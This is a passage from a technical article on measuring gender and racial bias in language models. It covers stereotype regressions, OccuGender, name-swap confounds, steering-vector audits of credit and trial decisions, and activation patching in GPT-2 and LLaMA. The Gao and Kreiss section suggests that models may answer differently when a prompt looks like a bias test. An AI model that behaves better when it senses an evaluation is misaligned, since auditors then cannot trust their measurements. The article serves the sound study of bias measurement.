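"He" therefore leads by about 21 percentage points, of which 14 come from the stereotype and 7 from the general lean. The general lean also explains why a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype rating would give "he" a lead of 39 points, while its female counterpart would give "she" a lead of only 25.

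If the target is equal odds for people of unknown gender, the ideal model has $a_s = b = 0$ and a large $a_f$. Using factual gender counts in a model's favor under the regression, but not under the total effect.

The table combines the 2023 figures for the original LLaMA models with those that Limisiewicz and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

| Model | $a_s$ (stereotype) | $a_f$ (factual gender) | $b$ (lean to "he") |
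|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.072 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 | 0.343 | 0.092 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.095 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.090 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 |

In every model, the stereotype coefficient is between 73% and 79% of the factual one. Neither a ninefold increase in size nor two new generations made these models rely less on stereotypes relative to factual gender.

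The regression explains only about half of the variation in $y$ in the original LLaMA models. The ratings come from American crowd workers, so $a_s$ captures only stereotypes that those workers shared. If a model associated a job with women for reasons the raters didn't have in mind, the association would count as unexplained variation.

### Pairing every job with every template

Chen and colleagues avoid human ratings by choosing jobs from US labour statistics. Their test, OccuGender, also addresses a problem in how researchers choose test sentences. StereoSet, an older test set, includes a sentence about a woman who was confident at something but afraid to face "the boys club in the industry". The writer chose both the adjectives and the rest of the sentence with a woman in mind, so if a model predicts "herself", the adjectives may not have influenced the prediction. The writer's intention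 is a confounder, a common cause of the stereotype in the adjectives and the template around them.

OccuGender removes this confounder by choosing the jobs and templates separately and using every combination. The effect of a job $s$ on the predicted gender $G$ is then a plain average over the set $T$ of templates:

$$P(G \mid do(S = s)) \approx \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} P(G \mid S = s,\, T = t)$$

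The test has 20 jobs dominated by women, 20 dominated by men and 50 templates. Half of the templates mention gender explicitly, as in an instruction to picture someone in the job and name the person's gender. The others only call for a pronoun, as in a prompt to continue a story about meeting someone with that job. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the expressions for each answer (male, female or "diverse"), then rescale the three totals to sum to 1.

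When asked directly, the ten models gave male answers 73.5% to 100% of the probability for male-dominated jobs. Because a model may lean male for every job, the difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs is a better measure of the stereotype. Llama 2 7B gave male answers 73.5% for male-dominated jobs and 45.2% for female-dominated ones, so the type of job moved the prediction by 28 points. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the figures were 96.2% and 8.3%, a difference of 88 points. Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce the stereotype, although in some models it raised the share of "diverse" answers, to as much as 13.6% on the direct questions.

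Using every combination makes the comparison between jobs fair, but it doesn't make the templates neutral. In early trials, Chen and colleagues found that models linked active phrasing, such as "gave me suggestions", with men. Using many templates reduces the influence of any one phrasing. The results are still averages over 50 prompts written with the help of ChatGPT, for jobs that are male- or female-dominated in the United States.

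### Cues that describe nobody in the sentence

In OccuGender, the job belongs to the person whose gender the model predicts. Someone who wants predictions to match labour statistics could defend some of the resulting differences, since most nurses are women. *Guilt by Association*, published in October 2026, tests cues for which that defence is much weaker.

In the study's direct condition, a person engages with something stereotyped, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the person is only near it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". Each sentence has a control without the cue, such as "Someone was walking down the street". The test covers 124 concepts, including shops, sports, jobs and school subjects, with four templates for each condition. The study tested nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 3 to 8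 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct condition. The study also looked at next-word probabilities in the four base models, using the change in the log odds of female words $F$ against male words $M$:

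$$\Delta LOR = \log \frac{P(F)}{P(M)}\bigg|_{\text{concept}} - \log \frac{P(F)}{P(M)}\bigg|_{\text{control}}$$

The average shift, with the sign reversed for concepts associated with men, was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which is 81% as large. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender, even though the cue gives almost no information about the person.

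Even the gender-neutral controls, such as a coffee shop, moved the odds slightly towards female words in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23. This offset largely cancels out in the overall average, but it makes the separate figures for female- and male-associated concepts less reliable. The sentences are short, so the size of the effect in a long document with many competing cues is unknown.

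These results suggest that a stereotyped cue can affect a prediction without the model treating it as a fact about the person. A test that only varies the person's own job or hobbies would not detect this effect.

### When the stereotype outweighs a stated gender

Matched sentences can also set a stereotype against factual gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (*Is She Even Relevant?*, 2026) did this in Dutch with BERT, an older type of model that learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They trained the model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and tested it on 5,148 sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber").

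Klein and colleagues compared internal representations instead of output probabilities. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to separate the activations of clearly male and clearly female words. They applied it to the vector for the job word and counted its output as correct when it matched the gender of the sentence's subject. Accuracy was 82.55% when the job fitted the stereotype and 43.71% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%, so when the stereotype and the stated gender conflicted, the probe's output matched the stereotype slightly more often.

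Dutch grammar contributes to this. Many Dutch job titles have a feminine form with its own ending, while the form without the ending was historically male and is now used for everyone. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the probe was right 83% of the time with the feminine form and only 9% with the general one. But the form of the title can't be the whole explanation, because the probe was right 60% of the time with the general form for women in stereotypically female jobs. The gap between 60% and 9% is better evidence of a stereotype.

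The result applies to the vector for one word in the last layer of a small model. The model might still represent the subject's gender correctly at the word "zij" and use it to choose a later pronoun. Klein and colleagues did not test the model's outputs, and they limit their conclusion to its representations.

### What a name brings with it

Tests on CVs, loans and medical cases usually signal gender through a name, which also carries other information. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that names signalling race also signal social status and familiarity, and that no name-based test can fully separate these signals. In their check, the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social status varied with race. They therefore interpret any difference as a response to everything the name suggests.

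Careful design can reduce the differences other than gender between male and female names. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), each male name shares a surname with a female one, and the first names come from 1985 birth statistics because every fictional applicant is 40. Each group has ten names so that one unusual name can't determine the result. First names can still suggest different social classes, and nobody can match them on every association a model might have learned.

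A name swap also leaves other traces of gender in place. Leininger and colleagues had five models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, pairing every profile with each of 40 names. They then deleted the names and other personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably identify which CVs the models had written for women. It relied on small differences in the choice between formally neutral words with similar meanings. If another model scored these CVs and an auditor swapped only the names, the gendered wording would stay, and the audit would miss any effect it had.

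The same happens with ethnicity. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models identified an applicant's ethnocultural group from the text of CVs without identifying details, with an overall success rate of 0.757. Changing the wording along with the name would include these traces in the test, but the two CVs would then differ in more than gender.

The size and direction of the measured bias can also depend on which cue signals the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that found this using 14.8 million prompts. A result from names alone may therefore not hold for pronouns or explicit statements of gender.

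### Random variation and wording

Many models give different answers when run twice on the same prompt. In an earlier study that Young and Matthews describe, a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If a name swap changed 8% of that agent's decisions, the result would not be evidence of a gender effect. An auditor has to measure this background variation first, then check whether the swap adds to it.

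Young and Matthews built such a baseline into their test. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same medical cases, varying the patient's race and sex. Some prompts stated these traits outright, and others signalled them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a 10-point scale, which is fairly strong evidence against a large bias in those ratings. The evidence on strong painkillers is weaker because, in the first of their two studies, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients received them.

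Even a measured baseline can mislead if it compares fewer scores than the test does. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared scores across six groups and found that the gap between the highest and lowest was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical runs. They took this as substantial bias, then realised that the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers. With normally distributed noise, the expected gap is 2.25 times as large even when there is no bias.

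Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of name. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh edited templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Depending on the task and the edit, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. *BiasTestGPT* (2023) also found that a few handwritten templates could lead to different conclusions than a large set of more natural sentences.

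These studies used older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models about people with traits such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt looked like a test question and whether it mentioned gender. For two versions of a prompt, they measured the change in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as

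$$APD = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} |P_1(g) - P_2(g)|$$

The measure is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other pronouns. For most models the average was about 0.5, so changing the framing moved about half of the probability. Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". When Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted or reversed.

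They suggest that models may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test. Part of the shift has a simpler explanation, which is that some of their prompts replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun" and so asked for a different kind of answer. Either way, a low bias score on test-like prompts is weak evidence about how a model writes when nobody has mentioned gender. Adding realistic detail can also change the results of hiring tests, so it matters when checking whether a correction has worked.

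## Measuring the effect by changing the model's internal gender signal

Researchers with access to a model's activations can change its representation of gender directly, instead of changing names or pronouns in the text. If a loan applicant's risk score moves when only that representation changes, the score depends on it, but it is hard to change the representation without changing anything else.

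### Why reading gender is not enough

A probe that can read gender from a model's activations doesn't show that the later layers use that information. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Hewitt and Liang (2019) also showed that a probe can score above chance even when the property it reads is noise.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, deleted the directions the probe relied on from every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

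Their experiments tested grammar in BERT, not gender. One probe identified a word's part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and another identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy. Removing the part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the information about phrase beginnings barely changed it (94.0% to 94.2%). Both properties were easy to detect, but of the two, the final step of word prediction used only part of speech. BERT may still use phrase beginnings in earlier layers, which this experiment left intact.

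Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Removing 264 random directions, the number removed for part of speech, lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. Removing the grammatical relations between words required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which lowered accuracy to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of that drop may have nothing to do with grammar.

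Removing a property can also remove whatever is correlated with it, which can make the estimate of its effect wrong. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) measured how large this error can be for gender. They trained classifiers to name the emotion in sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". For each sentence about a woman, they made a copy about a man. Comparing the classifier's probabilities for the two versions gave the true effect of gender. They then estimated the effect without the copies. They trained a second version of BERT to make gender unreadable while keeping race readable, built a classifier on it, and compared its predictions with the original classifier's.

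When gender and emotion were unrelated in the classifier's training data, the true effect of gender was 0.086. CausaLM estimated it at 0.125, and the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used gave 0.313. For race, the true effect was 0.014, CausaLM's estimate was 0.046, and the removal method gave 0.591. The removal method's estimate was therefore more than three times the true effect for gender and about forty times the true effect for race. Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because the removal method, unlike their own training, doesn't protect related information.

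Both methods delete the gender signal, but auditors usually want to know what would happen if the same applicant were a woman instead of a man. CausaLM also requires retraining the model, which can change more than its treatment of gender.

### Finding a gender direction

The current method, called steering, sets the gender signal to a chosen value while the model runs. It needs a gender direction, and the simplest is the difference between the male and female averages. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025), later published as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans replaced this with a weighted difference that uses the model's own gender predictions instead of human labels.

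Their source texts are sentences that ChatGPT wrote about women and men, using adjectives for stereotypical traits. In half of the sentences, they replaced the explicit gender words with neutral ones. Each prompt asks the model which gender a sentence indicates and supplies the start of the answer, such as "The gender mentioned is". The score for sentence $x$ is

$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

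where each probability is a total over words such as "she" and "woman", or "he" and "man". Sentences that score above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 count as male, and the rest are neutral. If $h_x$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $\bar h_o$ is the average activation for neutral sentences, the female vector is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} s_x\,(h_x - \bar h_o)}{\sum_{x \in F} s_x}$$

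The male vector has the same form. In both vectors, the sentences whose gender the model predicts most confidently get the most weight. Cyberey and colleagues scale both vectors to length one, then subtract the male vector from the female one to get the gender direction.

Each layer gives a different direction, so Cyberey and colleagues choose one by projecting held-out sentences onto each direction and checking whether they fall on the side that matches the model's answer. They give the most weight to mistakes on strongly gendered sentences and exclude the last 5% of layers. In eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between a sentence's position on the chosen direction and its score $s_x$ was 0.85 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for the unweighted difference.

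The chosen layers tend to be late. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer was 25 of 32, counting from zero. Steering there can't change what earlier layers have computed, so it measures only the part of gender's effect that passes through that layer.

### Setting the signal to a chosen value

Adding the same amount of the gender direction to every input would leave some inputs more female than others, because they start from different positions. The method therefore removes each input's own component first. Let $\hat v$ be the gender direction scaled to length one. The input's position along it, relative to neutral text, is

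$$\rho = (h - \bar h_o) \cdot \hat v$$

and the new activation is

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda k\,\hat v$$

The researcher chooses $\lambda$, usually between −1 (male) and 1 (female), where 0 puts the input at the neutral point. The constant $k$ converts $\lambda$ to the model's scale. It equals the range of positions $\rho$ in held-out sentences divided by the range of their scores $s_x$, ignoring the most extreme sentences at each end. A $\lambda$ of 1 then corresponds roughly to text that the model treats as certainly about a woman.

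A made-up activation with only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the neutral average is $(1, 2)$, and a loan applicant's activation is $(6, 2)$. The position along the gender direction is

$$\rho = (5, 0) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 3$$

Removing the gender signal leaves $(6, 2) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, -0.4)$. If positions in held-out sentences run from −3 to 3 and scores from −0.75 to 0.75, then $k = 6/1.5 = 4$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $(6.6, 2.8)$, and $\lambda = -1$ gives $(1.8, -3.6)$.

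Suppose the remaining layers compute the probability of a "Bad" credit rating as $0.30 + 0.01h_1 - 0.02h_2$. This probability is 0.39 at the male end, 0.35 at the neutral point and 0.31 at the female end. Each unit increase in $\lambda$ lowers it by 4 percentage points, so this model's rating depends on its gender representation.

Cyberey and colleagues also tested whether the direction controls pronouns in new sentences. They gave a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters about 1,200 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a surgeon reassures a patient. Positive values of $\lambda$ made female pronouns more likely, and negative values made male pronouns more likely. Neutral pronouns had the highest probability when $\lambda$ was near zero. The direction came from prompts that asked about gender, so its effect on a different task is good evidence that the model uses it.

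### An audit in six steps

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built an audit around this method. "White-box" means that the auditor can see and change the model's internal values. In their credit example, the six steps are:

1. Describe the setting. A bank asks a model to label loan applicants as "Good" or "Bad" credit risks.
2. State the requirement. Gender must not influence the label.
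3. Write the test inputs. The auditor turns applicants' records into short text profiles and gives the gender as "unknown".
4. Compute the gender direction from a separate set of texts.
5. Steer each profile to values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and record the probability of "Bad" each time.
6. Fit a straight line to the results and compare its slope with a threshold.

The slope, written $\bar S$, is the sensitivity score. A model meets the requirement of invariance to gender if

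$$|\bar S| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest effect the auditor is willing to call negligible. For a proper influence such as grades in college admissions, the auditor can set the opposite requirement, that the score be at least $\epsilon$. In geometric terms, invariance means that the gender direction is at right angles to the direction that determines credit risk. In the made-up example, the risk weights are $(0.01, -0.02)$, and their product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is −0.01. Multiplying by $k = 4$ gives the slope of −0.04.

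Cyberey and colleagues simulated four kinds of decision. In the trials, the models gave a verdict or a sentence based only on a transcript of something the defendant had said, in either African American Language or the English commonly spoken by white Americans. This task tested for racial bias. The credit task used 1,000 real German loan profiles and tested for gender bias. The admissions task gave the models an applicant's first name, grades, student clubs and recommendation letters. The diagnosis task used medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's sex could affect the answer. The last two tasks tested for both kinds of bias.

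The audit covered three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen 2.5) and three specialised ones for law, finance and medicine. In admissions and diagnosis, most group differences in the text-swap tests were under 1 percentage point, and the steering scores were low too. Steering therefore doesn't always produce a large effect.

### Steering compared with changing the text

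In the credit task, the two methods often disagreed. The table gives the change in the probability of "Bad" in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as safer borrowers than men. The first column comes from changing the stated gender in the profile, and the second from adding first names that Americans give almost exclusively to one gender. The last two columns give steering scores for two directions, one computed from the ChatGPT sentences and one from human-written texts.

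| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering, ChatGPT sentences | Steering, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Finance model (Llama 3 8B) | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would find almost no effect in Llama 3.1 and a small effect against women in the finance model. Steering showed a larger effect against men in both. In Qwen all the methods gave similar answers. (An appendix to the paper swaps Qwen's figures for stated gender and human texts, which doesn't affect this comparison.)

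The name test checked whether steering had found a real bias. Names reach the model as ordinary text, and they moved the rating in the same direction as steering in all four models. Cyberey and colleagues also measured each name's position on the gender direction. These positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among American babies given each name, so the direction follows a real-world pattern that the source sentences did not state.

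Llama 3.1's scores on the name test (−4.26) and under steering (−5.11) use different units, so their closeness does not show that the two effects are similar in size. The name test compares women with men, while the steering score is the change for one unit of $\lambda$, half the distance from −1 to 1. If the effect is linear, moving Llama 3.1 from the male end to the female end lowers the probability of "Bad" by about 10 points, more than twice the effect of the names. Names may shift the gender representation less than steering does, or steering may change something that names do not.

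The effect of names also depended on which names were included. When Cyberey and colleagues expanded the set from names given to only one gender to every name with a share of girls below 10% or above 90%, the effect in Llama 3.1 shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Such a steep drop is surprising, because a name that is 95% female is still a clear signal of gender. Names given to only one gender may differ from the others in rarity or ethnic association, which could explain part of their effect.

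In the trials, even the direction of the measured bias depended on the method. Llama 3.1 convicted speakers of African American Language 1.41 points less often than other speakers. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, it convicted Black defendants 14.44 points less often than white ones. Steering towards the Black end of the race direction raised convictions, with a score of 3.21. The legal model convicted speakers of African American Language 2.91 points more often than other speakers, but convicted Black defendants 14.70 points less often than white ones when the prompt stated race. Steering it gave a score of 19.66 with one race direction and 4.62 with another from a different layer.

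Cyberey and colleagues conclude that text-based tests are unreliable because their results depend so much on the cue. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the steering result is right. The trials had no equivalent of the name test, and the main race direction came from the same two collections of dialect text as the defendants' words, though from different sentences. Some of that text came from Twitter, so the direction may partly represent informal writing. Stating race explicitly may also make the models more lenient, in which case both results could be correct for different situations.

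### Whether the direction contains only gender

The gender direction comes partly from stereotyped text, and Cyberey and colleagues intend it to include associations with traits and occupations as well as explicit gender. Their weighting makes it more likely to include these associations. If a sentence describes "a person" as gentle and the model predicts that the person is a woman, the sentence counts as female when they compute the direction, although only the stereotype connects it with women. Moving the model's representation of a loan applicant along this direction may make the applicant seem gentler as well as more likely to be a woman.

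Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would count such associations as part of gender. But if a bank wants to know whether the model treats women and men with identical records differently, the measurement should exclude any effect of gentleness. A better direction for that purpose would come from labelled texts in which women and men have each trait equally often.

The authors' main evidence that steering isolates gender concerns the other facts in each profile. They used the Sobol' index, which measures the share of the variation in the model's output $y$ that a single input variable $x_i$ accounts for:

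$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[y \mid x_i])}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

In Llama 3.1, credit history accounted for 0.33 of the variation when the profile gave no gender or name, 0.34 under steering and 0.37 when the profile included a name. For the five most important variables in each of the four credit models, steering changed the share by at most 0.01, stating the gender by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. The changes were somewhat larger in admissions, where the share due to grades in Ministral fell from 0.63 to 0.59 under gender steering and rose to 0.69 when the prompt stated gender and race.

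These results suggest that steering doesn't disturb how the model uses credit history or savings. They are much weaker evidence that the direction contains only gender. If steering also made every applicant seem more careful, each applicant's estimated risk might fall by about the same amount. Credit history would still account for the same share of the variation, so the index would not change. The steered figures for the credit task are also averages over $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so they cover only the neutral point and the female side.

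The two gender directions had a cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.97 in the four credit models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of ChatGPT sentences, though human writing contains many of the same stereotypes. Similar directions can still give different scores. In Ministral, the similarity was 0.89, but one direction gave a score two and a half times the other.

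The direction can also miss part of the model's gender signal. In the 2025 experiments, Cyberey and colleagues removed each input's component along the direction and asked the models about gender again. The typical size of $s_x$, the model's preference for one gender, fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. A model like Llama could therefore have a low sensitivity score even if the rest of its gender signal affected its output.

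*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied five search models, which score how well a document matches a query. It found that the late attention heads that carry gender also respond to words the query and document share, so a gender direction computed from those heads may also change how the model matches words. Steering the late attention in one model favoured documents about women in one direction and documents about men in the other. Steering the initial word vectors instead shrank the gender difference in both directions, which random noise might also do. Testing both signs of $\lambda$ therefore helps to distinguish a gender effect from general disruption.

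### Activations that ordinary text does not produce

Even if a direction contained only gender, steering along it could give misleading results by creating activations that never occur when the model processes ordinary text. Suppose gender and a second quantity always change together in normal activations. Overwriting gender alone leaves the second quantity at its old value, so the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. The credit rating they compute may then differ from the one a real woman's profile would get. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such abnormal activations are common across a wide range of intervention methods. Some are harmless, but others lead to wrong conclusions about how a model normally works.

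In the audit, this could happen even at moderate values of $\lambda$. The method computes the direction from the last token of prompts that ask about gender, but the audit adds the direction at every token of the loan profile. Words such as "savings account" then carry as strong a gender signal as a pronoun might, which is unlikely in ordinary text. Cyberey and colleagues limit the risk by scaling $\lambda$ to the range they observed in held-out sentences, but they acknowledge that those sentences may not represent the texts in a real audit.

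They also acknowledge that some concepts may not lie along a straight line. If normal activations lie on a curved surface, a straight path between two of them leaves that surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates the surface and then moves along it.

The name test is the best evidence that the credit result is more than an artefact of unnatural activations, because names change the gender representation through the input text, as in normal use. The sensitivity score is meant to estimate the effect of a very small change, but the line is fitted over the whole range from −1 to 1. An auditor could also compare its slope with the slope between −0.2 and 0.2. If the two matched, the most extreme activations could not be responsible for the result.

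## Finding the parts of the model that carry the effect

Steering can show that a model's output depends on its gender representation, but not which components create that representation or pass it on. To find these components, researchers use activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts and copies one component's value from one run into the other. Causal mediation analysis uses activation patching to separate the effect that passes through a component from the effect that bypasses it.

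### One attention head, step by step

Take a single attention head working at "that", the last word of "The nurse said that ___". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".
2. Run it on "The man said that", record the same probabilities, and save the head's output at "that".
3. Run the nurse prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved value and let all later components compute as usual. The change in the pronoun probabilities gives the indirect effect, which passes through this head.
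4. Run the "man" prompt again, but hold the head at the value it had in the nurse run. Comparing the result with the original nurse run gives the direct effect, which bypasses the head.

Let $y(w, z_v)$ be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" when the prompt contains the word $w$ and the head has the value it would have for the word $v$. Vig and colleagues define the two effects for a prompt as

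$$IE = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

$$DE = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

and average them over many prompts. These are Pearl's definitions with the head in the place of the applicant's qualifications, except that they use proportional changes instead of differences.

GPT-2's ratio was 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man", which gave a total effect of 92.6. The following numbers for the head are invented. If copying the head's value from the "man" run doubled the ratio for "nurse" to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. If holding the head at its "nurse" value halved the ratio for "man" to 6.55, the direct effect would be 6.55/0.14 − 1, or about 45.8.

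The two effects add up to 46.8, only about half of the total, although the head doubles the odds of "he" in both sentences. If the effects were measured as logarithms of the ratios, they would add up exactly to the total. An indirect effect of 1 in a total of 92.6 therefore doesn't mean that the head carries about 1% of the gender signal.

### The first search, in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied this method to five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. To test neurons, they used prompts like the nurse sentence and changed the neurons at the occupation word. To test attention heads, they used sentences about two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she ___". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. They replaced "she" with "he" and copied each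 head's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the head's output. The results for neurons and heads come from different tasks.

In both tasks, a small part of the model was enough to reproduce the effect. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, and changing ten of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, about 4% were enough, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. A copy of the model with random parameters showed no such concentration among its heads. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which is partly why ten could match the whole set.

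Vig and colleagues also looked at what the three most influential heads attended to. In the nurse and farmer sentence, one head linked the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after the mention of that person, and a third to the other person.

Neurons seemed to interact strongly. In the small version, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of the difference may arise because they measure effects as proportional changes in a ratio, and independent changes of this kind multiply. If ten neurons each independently raised the ratio by half, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by $1.5^{10}$, an effect of about 57. For heads, the sum of the separate effects was within 12% of the joint effect. The total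 effects in that task were only about 0.1 to 1, so multiplying and adding give similar results.

The direct and indirect effects of the heads also added up to roughly the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a model with so many nonlinear steps. In every version except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the heads than around them.

In the sentences about two people, the effect grew with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest version to 1.05 in the largest on one test set. With the nurse-type prompts, the effect did not rise steadily with size, although it was largest in the largest version. Vig and colleagues suggest that bigger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. Another possible reason is that a model must work out whom "she" refers to before a stereotype can influence the answer, and small models are worse at this.

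For comparison, Vig and colleagues replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effect was smaller and spread much more evenly across the layers, so they found no compact set of components for gender-neutral reference.

### Where later searches found the effect

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) again studies the small version of GPT-2, using three search methods. The first is the patching procedure above. The second tests each connection between components and removes it if replacing its value barely changes the pronoun prediction. The connections that remain form a circuit. The third learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every head, and the weights are trained to change the pronoun prediction as much as possible while using as few heads and disturbing other predictions as little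 as possible.

Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, far more than the average of 0.05 expected if each method had picked ten of the 144 heads at random. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because all three used the same sentences and took replacement values from the same altered prompts. Most of the heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads in the middle layers.

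Cai and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which shrank the gap between "he" and "she". They then restored some components to their values from the undisturbed run and measured how much of the gap returned:

$$IE = |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|_{\text{restored}} - |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|_{\text{noisy}}$$

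Restoring the feed-forward or attention output of a single layer made little difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, which locates the effect only roughly. The effect peaked in two places, one of which was the early feed-forward layers at the occupation word. To check the role of these layers, they restored the vector at that word but held the feed-forward layers at their noisy values. Restoring early layers then had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the feed-forward layers add the gender signal to the occupation word.

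Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise only to the occupation word. They then fitted their regression to the effect of restoring each layer, to separate the stereotype from factual gender. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, the stereotype signal was strongest in feed-forward layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and 18 to 25 at the last word. In the last few layers, the feed-forward components pushed slightly against the stereotype. They focused on layers 18 to 25, which they also edited to reduce bias, because these layers seemed to carry less factual gender. Their results for the early layers agree with those of Cai and colleagues, so the two papers differ more in which layers they emphasise than in what they found at the occupation word.

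In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) replaced a model's activations for one occupation with those for an occupation of the opposite stereotype, such as "nanny" for a stereotypically male job. Replacing the output of feed-forward layers 1 to 5 at the occupation word reversed the ranking of "he" and "she" in 75% of sentences in Llama 3 8B and 73% in Mistral 7B. The share was lower in Llama 2 7B. Some failures came from occupations that the model splits into several tokens. "Entrepreneur" becomes three tokens, and the ranking reversed only when they replaced the activations at all three.

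| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Strongest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (heads) | GPT-2, five sizes | "She" to "he" in sentences about two people | Middle-layer heads |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Occupation to "man" or "woman" | Late heads at the last word |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Noise on every word | Early feed-forward layers at the occupation word, late attention at the last word |
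| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion parameters | Noise on the occupation word | Early feed-forward layers at the occupation word, mid-upper ones at the last word |
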